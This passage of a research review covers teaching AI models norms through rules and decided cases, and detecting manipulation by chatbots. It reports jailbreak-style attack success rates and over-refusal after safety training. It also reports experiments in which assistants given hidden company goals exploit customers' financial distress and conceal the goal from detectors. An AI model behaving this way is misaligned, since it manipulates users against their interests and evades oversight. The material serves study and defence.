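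In a second experiment, two of the models were fine-tuned on answers to about 500 harmful requests. Some answers contained reasoning from the detailed rules, some contained reasoning from the short rule and cases, and some were plain refusals.

| Training | Llama, rewriting | Llama, false pretenses | Deepthought, rewriting | Deepthought, false pretenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
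| Plain refusals | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Detailed rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Short rule and cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

Cases again did better than detailed rules, though by only about one point in one of the four comparisons. Plain refusals gave the best protection in three of the four, but they taught the models to refuse many harmless requests. Training on cases caused fewer of these refusals. Llama answered 85.2% of harmless requests afterward, down from 88.0%.

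Reinforcement learning removed even that drawback. The final method gave a model 1 point for a refusal with reasoning, 0 for a refusal without it, and −1 for complying with a harmful request. It also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Rewriting attacks on Llama then succeeded 20% of the time and false-pretense attacks 8%, and Llama answered 89.1% of harmless requests. But the researchers did not run the same reinforcement learning with the detailed rules, so the improvement may come from the training method rather than the cases.

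The comparisons also changed two things at once, because the prompt with cases had a much shorter rule. The cases may have had no effect while the detailed rules made the results worse. Testing the short rule without cases and the detailed rules with cases would have separated these effects.

Jin and colleagues compare their cases to legal precedents, but no authority decided them. They are examples of good and bad safety reasoning that the researchers selected or a model generated. The experiment therefore shows that including cases in a prompt or training set can affect a model's behavior, but not that a register of real decisions would have the same effect.

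### Why Caputo wants rules and cases together

Caputo argues that AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems conform to human values, has much in common with jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide. In both fields, people try to control what powerful decision-makers will do in situations that nobody has foreseen. They do this by writing general rules and using past examples to guide how those rules are applied.

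He argues for combining the two tools because each has a weakness. A model told to be "just" will rely on whatever meaning it picked up from its training data. Its developers cannot easily inspect that meaning, so they may be unable to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Cases make the instruction more specific, but they do not determine which of their features matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. A model that learns from cases about underage users of a website still has to infer whether age was the reason for the verdict.

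Caputo argues that rules can help identify the relevant similarities, and cases can show what the rules mean in practice. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo (2024) proposes a way to collect both. Participants would first choose a principle, such as fairness. A language model would then write examples of how the principle might apply in different situations, and participants would mark the ones that match their understanding of it. Researchers would then compare the answers of people who chose different principles.

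People may agree on a verdict for different reasons. One person might want a website to restrict children's accounts because children are vulnerable, and another because parents should decide what their children do. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. A developer could use the shared verdict without deciding which principle is right, so people with different values may find cases more acceptable than a constitution.

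Verdicts alone will not always be enough, because principles conflict. Caputo therefore also wants higher-order principles about which values take priority, such as one that protects minority rights from majority opinion. He follows Ronald Dworkin, who thought judges should reject any interpretation that fits past decisions badly, and then choose whichever remaining one shows the law in the best moral light.

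Feng and colleagues relied on experts to choose the dimensions. Caputo would also stop doing this, because experts may miss what matters to other groups. But the lawyers in the workshops knew, for instance, that privacy law varies from state to state, which many members of the public would not know. It seems better to ask both experts and the public.

Caputo acknowledges in the 2024 paper that his proposal still needs empirical testing. He also worries that a language model will mostly write typical examples of a principle, since models tend to produce likely text. Such examples would leave out the borderline cases, where people most need guidance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) has since described using legal rules, principles and methods to steer AI as a separate research field, intended to support other approaches to alignment rather than replace them.

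### Who decides the cases, and who chooses them?

Critics can object that ratings from the public are not precedents. A paid online worker who rates a chatbot's answer 4 out of 5 has no legal authority, hears no arguments and gives no reasons. The University of Washington team replies that people can accept a decision they disagree with if they consider the process legitimate, as they do with elections. That argument may hold for a community that votes on its own chatbot's behavior, but a small sample of paid workers has no similar claim to speak for all ChatGPT users.

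Written constitutions also lack authority, so this is not a reason to prefer rules to cases. In Anthropic's public consultation, two groups of participants disagreed about matters such as whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, and Caputo notes that the constitution left out the smaller group's distinctive values.

The lack of reasons is a problem more specific to cases. In Horty's theory of precedent, a verdict without a stated reason settles fewer new cases. Feng and colleagues planned to collect numerical ratings, but their workshops also recorded why experts preferred one response to another. Storing those explanations with the verdicts would partly solve the problem. Chen and Zhang used decisions by moderators, who, unlike the experts in those workshops, had real authority over their communities, but each precedent consisted of a comment and a verdict without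 an explanation.

Models are also unlikely to supply the missing reasoning unprompted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes asking a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model said yes without qualification and gave a tidy explanation, but gave the opposite answer when the question was reworded. A judge would normally compare several plausible readings and justify choosing one. A model that follows precedents could be more consistent and still fail to show that the question was open.

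A second objection is that the company selecting the cases could choose easy ones or leave out those in which its product behaved badly. Settlements also keep some disputes out of court, but a company can't settle without the other side's agreement. A large set of cases may also be harder for outsiders to check than a constitution of a few pages. But each case commits the company to a definite answer, which a promise to be fair does not. A developer could reduce the problem by letting an outside body draw cases at random from real conversations and publish the verdicts.

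### Does a capable model need cases?

A language model is trained on many uses of the word "unfair", so it may already be able to apply the concept. In a 2023 experiment that Caputo discusses, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model using a single general principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The model was better at detecting harmful content than one trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave the developers better control over particular kinds of behavior.

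That result shows that a model can do a lot with a vague rule, but not that it interprets the rule as its developers or users would. Kundu and colleagues warned that the interpretation would depend on culture, language and era. An experiment by He and colleagues confirms that different models can interpret the same principle differently, though it used fairly small models, and stronger ones might agree more often.

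A direct test would compare three models: one that receives only the rule, one that receives only the cases, and one that receives both. None of the main experiments does this. Chen and Zhang compared rules with cases but did not combine them. Jin and colleagues combined a short rule with cases but did not test either alone.

Existing results suggest that decided cases are likely to help most when a particular court or community applies a standard that cannot be inferred from the ordinary meaning of the word, such as the Spanish Supreme Court's two-point limit on default interest. OpenAI's o3-mini, working from descriptions of the unfair types, found most of the unfair CLAUDETTE clauses but also flagged many fair ones, so its standard evidently differed from the annotators'. GPT-4 Turbo had presumably already learned what a toxic post is, yet past ratings brought its verdicts much closer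 to each group's.

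## Could "manipulative" be learned as "unfair" has been?

On present evidence, only some kinds of manipulation could be learned as "unfair" has been. Some manipulation is built into web pages, such as a sale countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads. Every visitor gets the same design, so a program could learn to recognize it much as it learns to recognize an unfair clause. Manipulation in conversation is harder to recognize because a chatbot's reply can be manipulative toward one customer and harmless toward another, and the instructions that show its purpose may be visible only to the company.

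| | Unfair contract term | Manipulation by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Thing to judge | a clause in a standard form | a reply or a whole conversation |
| Wording | the same for every customer | new each time |
| Relevant facts outside the text | other terms, the market | the person's situation, the company's purpose, the effect on the person |
| Main sources of labels | courts and legal experts | students, paid workers and language models |

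The difference is one of degree, because unfairness can also depend on facts outside the text. In the CJEU's gas-price case, it mattered whether customers could actually switch suppliers. But such facts are often the same for all of a company's customers, so one ruling can cover everyone.

### Rival definitions

An airline customer asks the company's chat assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, put this case to a language model 20 times, and it recommended the refund every time. When they added a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, the model wrote that, "considering how tight things are right now", it would strongly suggest the voucher.

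Most people would probably call this manipulative, but definitions differ on what makes it so.

- **Process.** For Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, manipulation deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. It may exploit a bias or misrepresent the facts, and it wrongs the person even if it fails.
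- **Benefit.** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, define it as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit".
- **Vulnerability.** Jiang and colleagues study a narrower kind, in which a company's hidden goal leads an assistant to use a customer's disclosed weakness as a reason or as pressure.
- **Effect.** Someone might also say that manipulation has occurred only if it changed the person's decision for the worse. Akbulut and colleagues measure such outcomes separately from the process.

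Small changes to the airline conversation make these definitions disagree.

| Version of the conversation | Process | Benefit | Vulnerability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer follows the advice and takes the voucher. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She ignores the advice and takes the refund. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| There is no hidden goal. The assistant just reasons badly, in the same words, and she takes the voucher. | doubtful | no | no | yes |
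| The assistant never mentions her finances but falsely says refunds take a year, and she takes the voucher. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A consumer group's assistant exaggerates the voucher's drawbacks, and she takes the refund. | yes | no | no | no |

The first and third versions can have identical transcripts, yet three of the four definitions treat them differently. When the transcripts are identical, a program that sees nothing else has to give both versions the same verdict. People who label manipulation must also choose a definition first, whereas those who label contract terms can at least start from one legal test, however vague.

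### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the closest thing to a legal test for manipulative AI. The European Commission divides it into four conditions in guidelines published that month.

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore covers both the developer of a model and an airline that uses it.
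2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing images too briefly to notice. The Act does not define the other two. The Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" to mean designed or objectively aiming to influence behavior in a way that undermines free choice, and "deceptive" to mean presenting false or misleading information.
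3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behavior. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial.

All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly.

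The airline's assistant might meet the first three conditions, but the fourth is doubtful because the $270 the customer would give up is probably too little to count as significant harm in a single case. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how many people a practice affects and how vulnerable they are, so the case would be stronger if the assistant did this to thousands of poor customers. Article 5(1)(b), a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, does not require an impaired ability to make informed decisions, but it also requires significant harm.

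The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, and the Commission explains that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. However, the Commission would not apply the ban to incidental manipulation if the provider had taken suitable precautions, so the verdict can depend on what the provider did before the conversation began.

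The guidelines contain many examples and, unlike the Polish register of unfair clauses, include some of permitted conduct. A well-being chatbot breaks the ban if it exploits users' vulnerabilities to push them to exercise without rest or water, and this is likely to give someone a heart attack. A language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and users freely consent.

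An authority wrote these examples as illustrations, and nobody has argued or decided them as cases. Many also assume the answer to the hard question. One describes a system that tailors messages to people's vulnerabilities "to a point of creating significant harm", which doesn't help a program find that point. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. A decision about a real system would be a better training example, because it would apply the four conditions to facts that the company had a chance to dispute.

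### Decisions on deceptive design

Authorities have decided cases about dark patterns, interface designs that steer people against their own intentions. According to the law firm Schoenherr, the president of Poland's UOKiK has expressly used this term in six decisions, with fines totaling nearly 40 million zlotys. In 2022 he also ruled against Vinted, a marketplace for used clothes. Another law firm, WKB (2023), explains that Vinted's interface did not properly show buyers that they could pay less by buying without the buyer-protection fee. WKB also reports charges against Amazon over misleading information about product availability. A dataset should not record those charges as a verdict, since they are only accusations.

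The US Federal Trade Commission has brought some of the largest cases. Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over a button layout that led Fortnite players to buy things by accident. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a case about how it signed customers up for Prime and made it hard to cancel. Both cases settled, leaving most of the allegations without a ruling. The settlements show which designs the agency considered unlawful, but they are weaker labels than the court judgments behind the Polish register.

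The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the closest parallel to the law on unfair terms. Its annex, which originally had 31 entries, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is rushing the consumer by falsely claiming that an offer will be available for only a very limited time, which fits the restarting countdown. Courts must treat a listed practice as unfair, whereas the annex on contract terms is only indicative, but somebody still has to establish the facts. A program would have to reload the page or come back the next day to learn that a countdown is false.

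For practices that are not on the list, authorities usually ask whether the practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission recommends this case law as a source of inspiration for the AI Act and cites several CJEU rulings. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), the court did not require proof that a practice had changed anyone's behavior. In *Compass Banca* (2024), it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But a practice can be unfair under this directive without causing significant harm, so a program trained on these rulings would flag some conduct that the AI Act allows.

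A developer who wanted to use such decisions would first have to collect them. *"Dark patterns" targeted by EU institutions*, published by In Principle, points to an overview of EU and national cases, about ten pages long, in a Commission study. The Polish register, by comparison, put thousands of clauses in one list.

### Poland's project on manipulative interfaces

UOKiK has tried to build a detector for dark patterns, as it did for unfair clauses. Its EU-funded project began in 2023. UOKiK (2026) reported in March that its staff had analyzed more than 300 websites, mostly shops, to identify the most common dark patterns. Experts also examined the source code of 100 sites with dark patterns and extracted the parts that produced them. The websites and the code became training data. After a pilot with OpenAI's GPT-4, the authority developed a tool that examines a page's layout and code, and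 planned to test it next.

ARBUZ, the authority's tool for contracts, started from clauses already found unfair, whereas here the authority's staff chose the examples. Their judgments probably predict what the authority will pursue, but a court might disagree. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for the tool.

The project also tracked people's eye movements, facial expressions and brain activity as they looked at marketing material, and surveyed online shoppers, of whom 53% said they had bought something because of a message that a promotion was ending and 45% mentioned a countdown timer. These figures show that urgent messages lead people to buy, but not how often the urgency was false. A truthful notice that a sale ends tonight can also change what people buy, so a strong effect is not enough to make a design manipulative.

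Slides hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, list the project's main difficulties. Dark patterns vary widely and change quickly, there is no exhaustive list of them, and staff must continually review websites to keep the database current. Contract clauses change too, but companies have less reason to revise them often.

### Who labels manipulative conversations?

For conversations, researchers have mostly relied on students and language models. Wang and colleagues extracted 4,000 two-person dialogues from film scripts. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 from transcripts of web videos. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 chatbots and checked the replies for six kinds of dark pattern. Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models, with and without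 a company's goal.

| Material | Who labeled it | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Film dialogues | 17 students, three per dialogue | 0.60 |
| Web-video dialogues | 12 students, three per dialogue | 0.52 |
| Replies to 660 prompts | three language models, compared with people on a sample | 0.27 to 0.98, depending on the pattern and the model |
| Replies with and without a company's goal | two language models, checked by two people on 300 replies | 0.69 between the two people, on whether a reply exploited the customer's situation |

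CLAUDETTE's two experts had a kappa of 0.87 on unfair terms. People seem to agree less about manipulation, though the comparison with Gao's students is rough because the samples and the number of annotators differ. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, since the students had only a one-sentence definition.

Gao and colleagues accepted only annotators who matched at least 85% of MentalManip's labels on a test of 100 dialogues, so their web-video labels partly reflect the standard of the students who labeled MentalManip. If a program trained on one dataset did well on the other, that would be weaker evidence of a shared public understanding of manipulation than it seems.

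DarkBench shows how much results can depend on the judge. Its published average, with dark patterns in 48% of replies, matches the labels of one judge, GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro found dark patterns in 43% of the same replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32%. The judges differed even more on "user retention", defined as attempts to create a sense of friendship with the user, which they found in 49% to 77% of the relevant replies. In one prompt, the user asks the chatbot to talk every day because it seems friendly. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to, and people could disagree about whether that is kind or a way to keep a lonely customer.

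Agreement with people was highest, at 0.90 or more, for "harmful generation", such as writing an essay in favor of starvation diets. That has little to do with manipulating the user who asked for it. The prompts were also written to elicit bad behavior, so the 48% does not estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. All 14 chatbots date from 2024 or earlier.

### How well do programs detect it?

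Gao and colleagues tested programs on the film and web-video dialogues, using only those on which all three annotators had agreed. This excluded 27% of the film dialogues and 33% of the web-video dialogues, so the macro-F1 scores in the table leave out many of the borderline cases.

| System | Film dialogues | Web-video dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat, without training examples | 0.57 | 0.53 |
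| Claude Haiku 4.5, without training examples | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained on the dataset | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained on the dataset | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The two small models had extra training on invented dialogues and on explanations by a larger model. GPT-5 Chat flagged 94.5% of the manipulative web-video dialogues, but judging by its precision, it also flagged about 84% of the others. Its accuracy was 70.9%, and a program that called every dialogue manipulative would have scored 70.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini made a similar error with the CLAUDETTE clauses. Newer models may do better. The definition may also explain some of the errors, since almost any request is an attempt to influence somebody for the speaker's benefit.

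Learning to recognize abuse in general does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on seven existing datasets about toxic language or mental health, then tested it on the film dialogues. Its macro-F1 was at most 0.56, compared with 0.73 after training on the film dialogues.

It is also unclear how well film dialogues represent real life. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) argues that films follow familiar tropes and uses conversations from reality shows instead, though people on those shows may also perform for the cameras. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a detector trained on film dialogues had a macro-F1 of 0.67 on other film dialogues and 0.76 on computer-generated conversations about the abuse of women and girls. The higher score may only mean that the generated conversations were easier to classify. The detector flagged every conversation at the highest of five levels of escalation,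 but also 37% of those at the lowest.

*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) tested whether a model that had learned to recognize ways of manipulating information in conversation could apply that learning to real events. The model judged 121 courtroom videos as truthful or deceptive, without training on any of them. Its accuracy was 62%, compared with 53% before it learned to recognize manipulation, a gain of 11 videos. The test covered only deception, which is one form of manipulation.

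### Assistants with a hidden goal

The experiments of Jiang and colleagues are the most similar to the tests on contract terms, because they examine how companies treat customers. The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, and recorded which option a model preferred when it had no goal. They then made the other option the company's goal. In each case, the customer also mentioned either a situation, such as having little money, or its opposite.

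The nine open models in the study steered customers toward the other option in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal and in 54.1% when they had one. A goal also made these models more likely to use the customer's situation as leverage, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was no issue. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or financial strain in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the company's goal.

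The researchers then trained detectors to separate replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no training for the task, were right about 62% of the time.

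Another test shows why the message matters. The researchers kept each reply but replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, then had the language-model judges label the new pair. The verdict changed for 4,226 replies. For these, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance, while one given both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time. A list of forbidden replies would not work in such cases, because the verdict on the same reply depends on the message.

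Jiang and colleagues also tested detectors on a kind of case left out of the training data, which nobody seems to have done in published work on unfair terms. They trained the detectors on three of four customer situations (distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask) and tested them on the fourth. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four situations. Moving from open models to the companies' closed ones did not reduce performance. The detectors thus had more trouble with a new customer situation than with a new model, perhaps because models use different tactics on different people. They tend to tell poor customers that a purchase is a saving, and to offer lonely ones someone to rely on.

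Finding the company's purpose was much harder. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal and sound neutral, detectors trained on overt sales pitches could barely tell whether there was a goal, with an AUC of 0.61 for open models and 0.53 for closed ones. Two people judging 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the AUC for closed models to 0.84. An auditor can learn to recognize known ways of hiding a goal, but a company could invent new ones.

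These detectors learned from labels assigned by two language models. Where the two human checkers agreed with each other, the labels nearly always matched theirs. But no court or regulator has endorsed the line these labels draw between sales talk and manipulation.

### Manipulative words and their effects

A detector of manipulative wording may not predict whether people are harmed. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. Some participants talked to a version that was given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same goal that was told not to deceive them. A third group read information cards instead.

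In the experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance experiments, however, the manipulative version strengthened people's existing views more. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Labels based on technique would therefore often disagree with labels based on effect, and a verdict based on effects in one country might be wrong in another.

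Tests with simulated users cannot settle this question, because they can show which manipulation strategies a chatbot tries but not whether those strategies work on real people. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tested 13 models for 15 strategies over several turns, but a language model played the customer.

### What carries over from contract terms

Much of the advice on testing applies to both norms. Developers should hold out whole scenarios, as CLAUDETTE held out whole contracts, and should also hold out whole kinds of manipulation. Pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact are even more useful for "manipulative" than for "unfair", because changing one sentence by the customer can reverse the verdict. Human review of a random sample of passed replies also matters, because detectors can miss more exploitation of the people who most need protection. Jiang's detectors missed 15% to 29% of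 exploitative replies by open models to customers in a vulnerable situation, compared with 8% to 16% of those to other customers.

Methods that depend on standard wording work for web pages but not for conversations. An online shop shows the same countdown timer to everyone, so an authority can rule on it once, list it and look for equivalents. A chatbot may never give the same reply twice, and the most similar reply in a database may have gone to a customer in the opposite situation. An entry in a register of manipulative conversations would need the whole exchange, what the company knew about the person, the assistant's instructions and the reason for the verdict. Much of this is private, so the register would be harder to publish than a list of clauses.

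Chatbots are in one respect easier to investigate than human salespeople. An authority with access to the assistant can remove the company's instruction and ask the same question again, as Jiang and colleagues did 20 times with the voucher. If the advice changes, the instruction is the likely cause. Companies could also be required to register their assistants' commercial goals, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as a task for the platforms that host the assistants. A reviewer could then look up a goal instead of guessing it from the conversation, but would still have to decide whether the assistant pursued it by manipulation or by fair persuasion.
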